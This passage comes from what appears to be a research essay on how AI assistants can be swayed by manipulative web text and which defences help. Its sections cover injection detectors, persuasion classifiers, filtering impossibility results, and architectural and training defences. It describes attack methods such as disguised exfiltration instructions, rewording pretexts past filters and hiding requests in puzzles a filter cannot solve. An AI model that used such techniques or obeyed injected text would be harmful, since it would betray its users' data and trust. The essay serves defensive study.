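But the 80.5% doesn't show that those rules work on accurate text. The evidence in the attacks was fabricated, and Yang and colleagues don't report which rules produced the detections. Many of the answers also endorsed stereotypes about race, gender or religion, which are much easier to recognise than a slanted product description. The model also screened the chatbot's answers rather than the documents behind them, so it could intervene only after the text had influenced the chatbot.

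The policy doesn't clearly permit or prohibit Service B's page. It prohibits false authority, and the page mentions security experts who may never have examined Service B. But the page states only that those experts value off-site backups, which is true. A developer could add a rule against irrelevant appeals to experts, but it would also flag many honest vendors who use the same stock phrase.

### Training on reworded attacks

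In Pai's experiment, Gemini detected attacks better when its prompt included a few disguised instructions. Developers can do the same in training by giving a detector many rewordings of each attack, so that it learns to ignore the style.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, did this with a classifier that judges a document one sentence at a time. It measures how much each sentence changes the meaning of the whole. Let $q$ be the user's request, $s$ the document, $s_{-j}$ the document without sentence $s_j$, and $\phi$ an encoder that turns text into a vector. The classifier receives

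$$x_j = \big[\,\phi(s_j),\ \ \phi(q,s) - \phi(q,s_{-j})\,\big].$$

The first part represents the sentence by itself. The second represents what the sentence adds to the request and the rest of the document, so a demand for a bank transfer in a restaurant review should stand out. The system deletes the sentences the classifier flags and passes on the rest.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, injected commands succeeded in 59.6% of trials against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent and in none of the trials with the classifier. When an attacker could keep rewriting the commands to get past the defence, the commands succeeded in 52.5% of trials without the classifier and 8.0% with it. The classifier also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 65.8% to 57.6%.

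These figures are for a classifier trained only on original attacks. Liu and colleagues then had a language model paraphrase the malicious sentences and added different proportions of these paraphrases to the training data. On AgentDojo, this could reduce the rewriting attacker's success rate to zero, with a modest further loss of completed tasks. The loss varied a lot by type of work. The extra training caused almost no loss in banking tasks, but in tasks on GitHub, a site for sharing code, it made the agent much less useful and only slightly safer.

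Training on more rewordings doesn't always give better protection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment in which researchers retrained one copy of a small agent model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. On 40 difficult tasks, the worst of three new attacks hijacked the agent trained on the larger collection 19 times and the other agent 11 times. The researchers saw the same pattern in three of four set-ups. They suspect that the larger collection was mostly rewordings of a few tricks. The experiment retrained agents, not detectors, but a detector trained on many versions of the same trick could have the same weakness.

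All the attacks in these two experiments contained instructions, so the detectors could learn to recognise an instruction even when its wording changed. Service B's paragraph contains no instructions. Its sentence about experts also fits naturally into a page about backups, so a classifier that looks for out-of-place sentences is unlikely to delete it.

### Detectors of persuasion and propaganda

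Researchers in computational linguistics have spent years on a closer problem, recognising persuasion and propaganda in news and social media. Their labels describe how a text is meant to influence people and usually don't record whether its claims are true.

They mostly report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that really belong to the category, and recall $R$, the share of the category that the detector flags:

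$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. If half the texts are persuasive, a detector that flags every text has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.67 even though it can't tell persuasive texts from the rest.

*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could tell if a news sentence contained any of 23 propaganda techniques. On the English sentences, GPT-5 scored 0.657, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.673, and a small model fine-tuned on the task scored 0.735. These scores average the F1 for propaganda and the F1 for ordinary sentences, and random guessing scored 0.470. So current models do better than chance, but they make far too many errors to filter web pages unsupervised.

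Detection scores vary greatly between manipulation techniques. In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) asked language models which of 14 techniques appeared in each news article. The best model scored 0.64 overall, with a precision of 54% and a recall of 78%. For loaded language, the best score was 0.95, partly because the technique is so common that answering "present" is usually right. No model scored above 0.43 for appeals to authority, which are closer to what Service B's page does. For the bandwagon technique, which presents a view as popular, the best score was 0.21. The detectors therefore did badly on authority and social proof, the two kinds of copy that most influenced models' product recommendations in Chu and Hou's skincare test.

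*When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports a more optimistic figure, an average F1 of 0.82 across techniques, and two annotators labelled 200 articles as propaganda or not with almost perfect agreement. Its detector can reliably catch flag-waving, loaded language, appeals to fear, name-calling and exaggeration, which all tend to be conspicuous. The researchers dropped a sixth technique, casting doubt, because people agreed on it too rarely. By contrast, *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) reports scores of only 0.26 to 0.40 for six language models asked to identify broad persuasion strategies without training examples.

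A subjectivity detector separates opinion from factual reporting. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) includes one with an F1 of 0.78 on English sentences, 0.74 on German and 0.87 on Turkish. Even with respectable scores, such a detector is of limited use against careful manipulation because of how subjectivity is defined. *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) quotes the labelling rules of a leading competition, which count factual statements and reported opinions of third parties as objective. A detector that followed these rules perfectly would label "Security experts agree that regular off-site backups are valuable" as objective, because the sentence reports the opinion of third parties.

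### When the persuasion becomes subtler

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, came closest to testing these detectors on style alone. They took texts from news articles, diplomats' posts and a Reddit debating forum, all labelled as persuasive by people. They then had language models rewrite each text in several ways, including a plain paraphrase, a more strongly persuasive version and a subtler version, with instructions to keep the original content in all three. They didn't check whether the claims were true.

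Four language models then had to separate the persuasive texts from an equal number of non-persuasive ones. These are the F1 scores for the news texts:

| Detector | Human-written | Paraphrased | Stronger | Subtler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

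Paraphrasing barely affected detection, and stronger persuasion was easier to detect. Subtler rewrites lowered the detectors' scores by about 20% on average across the English collections, and the same pattern appeared in five other languages. On the subtler news texts, all four detectors scored below the 0.67 they would have got by flagging everything. The subtler rewrites used "might" more often, with more plain statements and fewer exclamations and rhetorical questions.

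A subtler text might also persuade less, so missing it might do less harm. Modzelewski and colleagues had annotators check 400 of the generated texts, and nearly all were persuasive and followed the instructions. But the researchers didn't measure whether any version changed a reader's opinion or a model's answer. The detectors were fairly small models with no examples or training for the task, so a stronger one might do better.

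### A ceiling for every detector

A detector can't separate texts that manipulators and honest writers are equally likely to produce, so better models and more training data can improve these scores only up to a limit that we can calculate.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a manipulated page has the text $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that an honest page has it. Let $a(x)$, between 0 and 1, be the probability that the detector flags that text. The hit rate $H$ is the share of manipulated pages it flags, and $F$ is its false-positive rate:

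$$H = \sum_x a(x)\,p(x), \qquad F = \sum_x a(x)\,q(x).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$H - F = \sum_x a(x)\,[p(x)-q(x)] \;\le \sum_{x:\,p(x)>q(x)} [p(x)-q(x)].$$

The inequality holds because the sum is largest when the detector always flags the texts that are more common among manipulated pages and never flags the others. The quantity on the right is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It is 0 if manipulators and honest writers produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

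A detector's hit rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.3 and the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of honest pages, the detector can catch at most 31% of manipulated ones. This limit applies to any detector whose only input is the text, however large its model.

The real figure can be much lower. Suppose product pages come in three kinds, in these invented proportions:

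| Kind of page | Honest pages | Manipulated pages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain specifications | 50% | 20% |
| Specifications with general praise | 30% | 50% |
| Specifications with appeals to experts | 20% | 30% |

The distance is 0.3, because the share of manipulated pages exceeds the share of honest pages by 20 points in the second row and 10 points in the third. Flagging every page in those two rows would catch 80% of the manipulated pages but also flag half the honest ones. To keep false alarms at 1%, the detector could flag only one in 30 of the pages with general praise, which would catch about 1.7% of the manipulated pages. A detector gets close to the 31% ceiling only if some manipulated pages contain things that honest writers almost never write.

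Nobody has measured the distance for stylistic manipulation of true text, and 0.3 is only an illustration. A working detector does give a minimum, though. The tailored policy flagged 80.5% of attacked answers and 1.4% of normal ones, so the distance between those two sets must be at least 0.79. Text with fabricated evidence is evidently quite different from an ordinary answer. The detector in *SCI-Defense* flagged text in an authoritative tone hardly more often than honest text, which may be because the distance is small or because the detector is weak.

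Attackers can reduce the distance by imitating honest writers. They can even use honest writers' work, as Gong and colleagues did when they started from real one-sided arguments.

### One manipulated page in a thousand

Even a detector that comes close to the ceiling can be impractical if manipulation is rare. Suppose a detector screens 100,000 pages, of which 100 are manipulated. It catches 30% of the manipulated pages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

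- It flags 30 of the 100 manipulated pages and misses 70.
- It flags 1% of the 99,900 honest pages, which is 999.

Of the 1,029 pages the detector flags, 30 are manipulated, so its precision is about 3%. A person who checked every flagged page would read about 33 honest pages for each manipulated one, and a system that deleted every flagged page would remove mostly honest ones. For half the flagged pages to be manipulated, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.03%.

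The result depends heavily on how common manipulation is. If $\pi$ is the share of manipulated pages, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}.$$

With the same detector, a share of 10% would raise the precision to 77%. The share of injected instructions on the open web appears to be far below one in a thousand. Rai cites a survey by Khodayari and colleagues of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. Manipulative wording could be much more common, especially on pages that sell something. Counting it would first require a definition of manipulation that people could apply consistently.

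### The enthusiast and the attacker

Such a definition is hard to write because the same sentence can be honest or manipulative depending on who publishes it. Suppose a review says, "I've used Service B for three years and never lost a file." A satisfied customer might write this because it is useful to know. An attacker might find 50 such customers among thousands and republish only their reviews. The sentence is the same and true in both cases, so a detector that gets only the sentence can't give it two labels.

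Annotators disagree even when they don't have to judge an author's motives. For the English part of *ProBel*, Kmainasi and colleagues compared individual annotators' choices of passages and techniques with the final labels, and agreement was 0.535 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Creanga and colleagues used a news collection whose six professional annotators had been trained for the task, and agreement there was about 0.6. A detector trained on such labels learns a compromise between people who disagree, and some of its measured errors are labels that another annotator would have chosen.

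A developer could avoid the question of motive by defining manipulation by its effect. A page would count as manipulative if its wording changed the assistant's recommendation without giving a relevant reason. The honest enthusiast's page would then count too, which is reasonable if the aim is to keep recommendations balanced rather than to punish attackers. But the effect depends on the assistant, the question and the competing pages. Service B's paragraph might change the recommendation when the competing page is Service A's plain list, but have no effect when the competing page also mentions experts. A detector given only the paragraph therefore couldn't apply this definition reliably.

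### Evidence from outside the text

The ceiling depends on the information a detector receives, so more information can raise it. Let $z$ stand for facts about a page other than its text, such as who published it and when. A detector that receives both $x$ and $z$ can ignore $z$, so adding $z$ can't shrink the distance between manipulated and honest pages, and may increase it considerably.

A record of where a text came from, called its provenance, can distinguish a customer's review from the same words on a site the vendor owns. Comparing documents can show that one side of an argument dominates the most relevant results, which is the pattern BiasDef uses. Publishing patterns can show that 40 new websites posted similar praise in the same week.

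Suppose that 60% of manipulated pages belong to such a burst of publishing, compared with 0.5% of honest pages. These invented numbers illustrate how much a signal from outside the text could add. The distance would be at least 0.595, however the pages were worded. Among the 100,000 pages in the earlier example, a detector using only this signal would catch 60 of the 100 manipulated pages and flag about 500 honest ones. Its precision would be 11%, nearly four times that of the text detector, but most of its alarms would still be false.

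Outside evidence can be ambiguous too. Honest companies also send a press release to many sites on the same day, and an attacker can publish slowly or buy an old website with a good reputation. The vendor published Service B's page under its own name, so the page's provenance is clear, but that doesn't settle whether the reference to security experts is manipulation or normal advertising. Comparing the page with Service A's would help more.

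### What the impossibility theorems prove

Computer scientists have also proved formal limits on filtering, but those theorems concern a different obstacle, so they don't rule out a filter that catches manipulation.

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), David Glukhov and colleagues show that whether a model's output has a forbidden meaning can be undecidable, so no procedure gives the right answer in every case. They also point out that a model able to follow instructions can encrypt a forbidden answer so that the filter can't read it, or supply it in pieces that are each harmless. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Sarah Ball and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. An attacker can hide the harmful request in a puzzle that the model has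 enough computing power to solve but the smaller filter does not.

These results rule out a guarantee that a filter alone can make a model safe against every attacker. They don't show that filters fail on ordinary web pages. A filter that makes some mistakes may still be useful, and it could reject a product page that contained encrypted text.

The theorems also rely on hidden content, while Service B's paragraph is in plain English. A filter with more computing power could solve Ball and colleagues' puzzle and read the request inside. But reading the customer's review more closely wouldn't help, because the attacker republishes the customer's words unchanged.

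## What still works when the text gets through?

If a filter can't tell a satisfied customer's review from an attacker's copy of it, some manipulative text will reach the model. OpenAI argued in March 2026 that developers should design for this. It said the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a con artist wins people over with a plausible story. In one example from 2025, an email that looked like routine follow-up on a company restructuring contained instructions for the assistant to send an employee's name and address to an outside system. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing.

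OpenAI writes that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss such fully developed attacks, because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company caps refunds and uses software to flag suspicious emails, which keeps the loss small even though the worker may still believe a false story.

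ChatGPT's designers apply the same idea by looking for a source (a way to influence the model) that connects to a sink (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context). If the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, a check called Safe Url either asks the user to approve the transfer or blocks it. The check doesn't have to determine whether the text that prompted the transfer was manipulative.

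The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called an earlier version of this comparison misleading. It argued that con artists exploit people's trust and haste, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw: the model can't separate a user's instructions from an attacker's. That objection is fair when the text contains commands, but it is weaker for Service B's paragraph, which would influence a model in much the same way as it influences a shopper.

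### The case for keeping filters

Google gives filters a larger role, listing classifiers for injected instructions first among five layers of protection for Gemini, its assistant (Google, 2025). Other layers include removing suspicious links and asking users for confirmation. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem that can be solved once and left alone. Google's staff and outside researchers keep finding new attacks, and software generates variants of each one. Google retrains its classifiers on some of the variants and tests them on others. In the meantime, a simple rule can block a particular attack much sooner. No single layer has to catch everything, and The Hacker News (2025) quotes the view that robustness will need defences at each layer of a system, down to the hardware.

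*The Framing Gap* supports part of this case. Its test agent holds a secret code and summarises a web page that contains an instruction to send the code elsewhere. GPT-4o never obeyed openly worded instructions, but it leaked the code in 40% of trials when the page presented the transfer as a routine technical step. A separate detector, a small OpenAI model told to look for requests to disclose or transmit a secret, flagged the disguised instructions in all 80 trials and never flagged a clean page. Its prompt was tailored to this kind of attack, so a general detector would probably do worse.

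In the same study, an attacker who tried three rewordings of one successful pretext had about a 96% chance that at least one would work. Thirteen pretexts written from scratch failed in all 130 trials. A filter that recognises known pretexts and their rewordings would therefore remove the attacker's easiest option, although automated search might find new pretexts faster than people do.

OpenAI and Google differ mainly in emphasis, since Google also asks users for confirmation and OpenAI also trains its models to refuse. The argument for filters is convincing for injected instructions, which attackers can copy in bulk, but it gives little reason to expect a filter to catch Service B's paragraph.

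### When the harm is an action

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) points out that teams building on hosted models can't change what a model believes, only what it is permitted to do. That is enough to prevent many harmful actions. *The Framing Gap* compared several defences for an agent that ran on Llama 3.1 8B, all against disguised instructions:

| Defence | How it works | Trials with a leak |
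|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.2% |
| Separate channel | Passes the page to the model in a field for data | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 32.5% |
| Planner/reader split | Keeps the page away from the part that acts | 0% |
| Destination allow-list | Sends data only to approved addresses | 0% |

Neither SecAlign nor the separate channel solved the problem. Identical set-ups could differ by about 13 percentage points between runs, so the results don't show that either defence made it worse.

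In the planner/reader split, one model call chooses the action without seeing the page, and another summarises the page without having the secret. The page can distort the summary, but the reader can't leak a secret it doesn't have. The allow-list is simpler because it checks only the address. Both zeros follow from the design, as *The Framing Gap* acknowledges, so they mainly confirm that the design works as intended. Both defences also have drawbacks. An allow-list blocks legitimate transfers to new addresses. The split preserved nine out of ten useful summaries, but it would reduce usefulness more in tasks where the next step depends on what the page contains.

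CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is a fuller version of the split. A model writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking where every value came from. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Injected instructions succeeded in 20 of 13,935 trials, compared with 2,322 for agents with no defence. But CaMeL completed fewer ordinary tasks than the undefended agents (24.9% compared with 59.4%), partly because small models often failed to write a working program.

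Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, commits to its list of consequential actions before it reads any outside text. Ordinary code then checks that each recipient, amount or other key value appears in the user's request. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 trials, but CapLite completed only 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% for the undefended agents.

Suppose the backup assistant can also buy a subscription. Limits like these could stop a web page from raising the price above the user's maximum or sending the payment to a stranger. But if marketing copy led the assistant to buy Service B, they wouldn't block the purchase, since the user authorised buying from either company. Wang and colleagues found the same gap in their tests, where permitted tool calls looked valid and passed the policy checks even when an attack had corrupted the reasoning behind them.

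A confirmation request helps only if the user has a reason to object. "Buy one year of Service B?" would look reasonable to a user who had just read the assistant's recommendation.

### When the harm is a slanted answer

If the user wants only a recommendation, there is no action to block. Xu and colleagues left 20 of their benchmark's 949 attack cases out of the success rate because the attacker wanted only a sentence in the final answer. They state that CapLite does not defend against this. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes another system that blocks unauthorised actions, also excludes "text-to-text" attacks, such as making an agent summarise an email wrongly. *AttriGuard* (2026) puts biased reviews of academic papers in the same category.

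The limit also follows from CaMeL's design. The interpreter can stop an untrusted value from entering a payment or an email, but a recommendation has to draw on the untrusted pages. Every step could therefore follow the interpreter's rules, and the answer could still favour Service B.

Developers can still reduce the influence of slanted text on an answer. They can give the model better evidence, limit how much each document counts, or change how the model responds to style.

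### Finding independent sources

The simplest method is to retrieve pages from people who have no stake in the answer. In Triedman and Shmatikov's experiment, a single opposing argument could undo a one-sided verdict. For the backup services, the assistant could look for a magazine's restoration tests and a public record of outages.

Sources at different web addresses aren't necessarily independent. Forty sites may repeat one press release, and Schuster and colleagues found that repetition alone could make models prefer a less credible source. A search may also find nothing independent about a small company. BiasDef can remove a cluster of one-sided passages, but it can't provide the missing independent reviews.

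Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, try to identify reliable sources by how they corroborate one another. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, works in four steps:

1. To assess a source, a model summarises the *other* sources and splits the summary into separate claims.
2. It records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim.
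3. The system scores the source by how often its positions match those of its peers, beyond the agreement one would expect by chance.
4. It discards low-scoring sources and writes the answer from the rest.

To remove chance agreement, the system compares two sources on the same claim and then on two different ones. If $r_{ik}$ is source $i$'s position on claim $k$, its score against source $j$ on that claim is

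$$\sigma_{ikj} = \mathbb{1}[r_{ik}=r_{jk}] - \mathbb{1}[r_{i\ell}=r_{jm}],$$

where $\ell$ and $m$ are two other claims. Each bracket counts as 1 only if both sources take a side and their positions match. A group of websites that contradicts everything gains nothing, because its members agree just as often on unrelated claims.

In the main tests, each question had seven sources. Four were accurate paraphrases, one was correct but thin, one made a plausible false claim, and one contained an injected instruction. The method raised the share of correct answers from 25.1% to 72.3% on Natural Questions and from 15.6% to 77.1% on a second collection. Keeping only the claims that most sources supported produced correct answers about 38% of the time on each. At commercial prices, the method cost about seven cents per question.

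These are large gains against false claims and commands, but the scoring rule has a particular problem with true text. Under Jiang and colleagues' assumptions, a source's expected score is proportional to

$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha_i\,\eta_i.$$

$\pi$ is the probability that a claim is correct, $\alpha_i$ is the share of claims that source $i$ supports or disputes, and $\eta_i$ measures how well the source separates correct claims from incorrect ones. As $\pi$ approaches 1, the expression approaches zero for every source. If all the pages about the backup services are accurate, they will support every claim they mention. The positions of two pages will then match as often on different claims as on the same claim, so the score can't separate a fair page from a slanted one.

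If Service B's page leaves out the company's outage, $\alpha_i$ falls a little, just as it would for a short but honest page. Jiang and colleagues treat silence as a fixed feature of a document, but a writer who misleads with selective truth chooses what to leave out. If Service B's page passes the test, the model writes its answer from the original page, including the marketing copy.

### Limiting the weight of each document

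*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a method in which the model answers the question several times, each time from a separate passage or small group of passages, and the answers are then combined. The method doesn't try to work out which documents are reliable, but a manipulative passage can influence only its own group's answer.

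For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose an attacker controls $k'$ passages, each in its own group. If the leading answer has $v_1$ votes from the honest passages and the runner-up has $v_2$, the attacker can't change the result when

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'.$$

If nine honest passages vote 6 to 3, one planted passage can't change the result, but if they vote 5 to 4, it can force a tie. For written answers, one version of the method collects keywords from the separate answers, discards the rare ones, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in at least two of ten usable answers to be kept.

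Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions when an attacker controlled one of ten passages, whatever the attacker wrote in it. In actual attacks with false claims or injected commands, the attacker's success rate fell to 15% or less, from more than 90% in the worst undefended cases. The method reduced accuracy only slightly on most question-answering tests and took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, which are all old now, but the voting argument doesn't depend on the model's age.

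RobustRAG suits true but manipulative text better than most defences, because it limits a passage's influence whether the passage is false, slanted or honest. But its guarantee needs a clear majority among the honest passages, which is a serious weakness here because two equally good backup services would tend to split the vote. Wording had the most influence in the experiments where nothing else settled the question, and in such cases one extra vote can decide the result.

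Isolation also makes comparison difficult. A model that reads only Service B's page can't take into account that Service A has the same encryption. If each vendor's page produced a vote for its own product, the result would be a tie. That is correct here, but the vote would also tie if one service were much worse. The method would work better with ten independent reviews that each covered both services. An attacker who fills half the results, as in epistemic bias injection, removes the guarantee.

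*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a later method that checks documents for contradictions and keeps a largest possible set of documents that don't contradict each other. This can exclude a false claim when most sources disagree with it. Service B's paragraph contradicts nothing on Service A's page, so both would stay in the set.

### Showing the evidence and comparing the facts

An assistant can also tell the user where its reasons came from. It might recommend Service B and add that the only evidence for the praise is the company's own page. The user could then discount the praise or look for another source. A system such as CaMeL, which already tracks the origin of each value, could supply some of this information about sources.

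Nobody seems to have measured whether such notices protect people from accurate but loaded text. Users may not read them, and a respectable name can make a weak reason look stronger. The notice would have to distinguish the experts a page mentions from the company that chose to mention them, because a label like "source: security experts" would repeat the manipulation.

A shared table of facts would leave out Service B's general praise, and a developer can also have ordinary code compare the entries. If price, storage, encryption, backup frequency and version history all match, the code returns a tie, which the language model may explain but not overrule.

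The table can also expose some omissions. If it has a row for outages and Service B's page doesn't mention any, the system can report the gap or search for an independent record instead of assuming there were none. But a model still has to extract the facts correctly, and someone has to decide how much each row counts. No one seems to have tested this approach directly on loaded text.

### Teaching a model to discount style

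The remaining option is to make the model itself less responsive to irrelevant cues, and the simplest way to try is to warn it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on choosing between a correct answer and a false one with invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time without a warning about authority cues and 90.6% of the time with one. Asking it to criticise its first judgement raised the figure only to 84.4%. It often identified the citation as fabricated but still labelled its judgement unbiased.

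Confident wording had much less effect on Claude. When the false answer sounded certain and the correct one hesitant, Claude chose correctly 99% of the time without any warning. But these questions were factual and had clear answers, and the user of the backup assistant has no such question to ask.

Consistency training aims for a more lasting change by teaching a model to respond the same way to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as to the same prompt without it. Applied to style, it would teach a model to give the same answer whether a page's wording is loaded or plain. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) reports that two forms of this training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues. One form matches the model's written answers across the two prompts, and the other matches its internal activations.

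In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) examined what models learn from this training. They trained two small models with four methods, using multiple-choice questions and hints such as "I believe the answer is B". The hints gave no evidence, and about 80% of those in the training data named a wrong answer. All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, but they reduced the influence of correct hints by about as much.

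The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, hints always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues put a hint at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. An agent may encounter a product page at many points in its work, so a developer would have to train and test with hints at all of those points.

Training a model to resist flattery or pressure from users may not help much with web pages. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, attached a note to trivia questions that attributed a false answer to a "verified source". In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct. They then looked inside several open-weight models for a direction in the activations associated with such a source. If $h$ is an activation and $\hat v$ the direction,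 they removed it by computing

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

In Qwen3.5, this cut agreement with the false source by 69.6 percentage points. Removing a direction associated with a user's claim of expertise cut agreement by only 10.8 points, which suggests the model processes the two cues partly separately.

Removing a more general authority direction reduced agreement with false sources in four of five model families, with no detectable loss on small tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But Kumar and Chopra derived that direction from endorsements of both correct and incorrect answers, so removing it may also weaken a model's response to sources that deserve trust. The method requires access to a model's internal activations, which most customers of a commercial model don't have.

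A model that ignored every mention of experts would treat Service B's page more fairly, but it would also ignore an independent audit showing that Service B's encryption was broken. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist persuasion became much worse at accepting correct arguments. Models trained on examples of both resisting and accepting persuasion had the best overall accuracy. The backup assistant's training data would need pages like Service B's, where the experts are irrelevant, and similar-looking pages where an expert's finding should change the recommendation.
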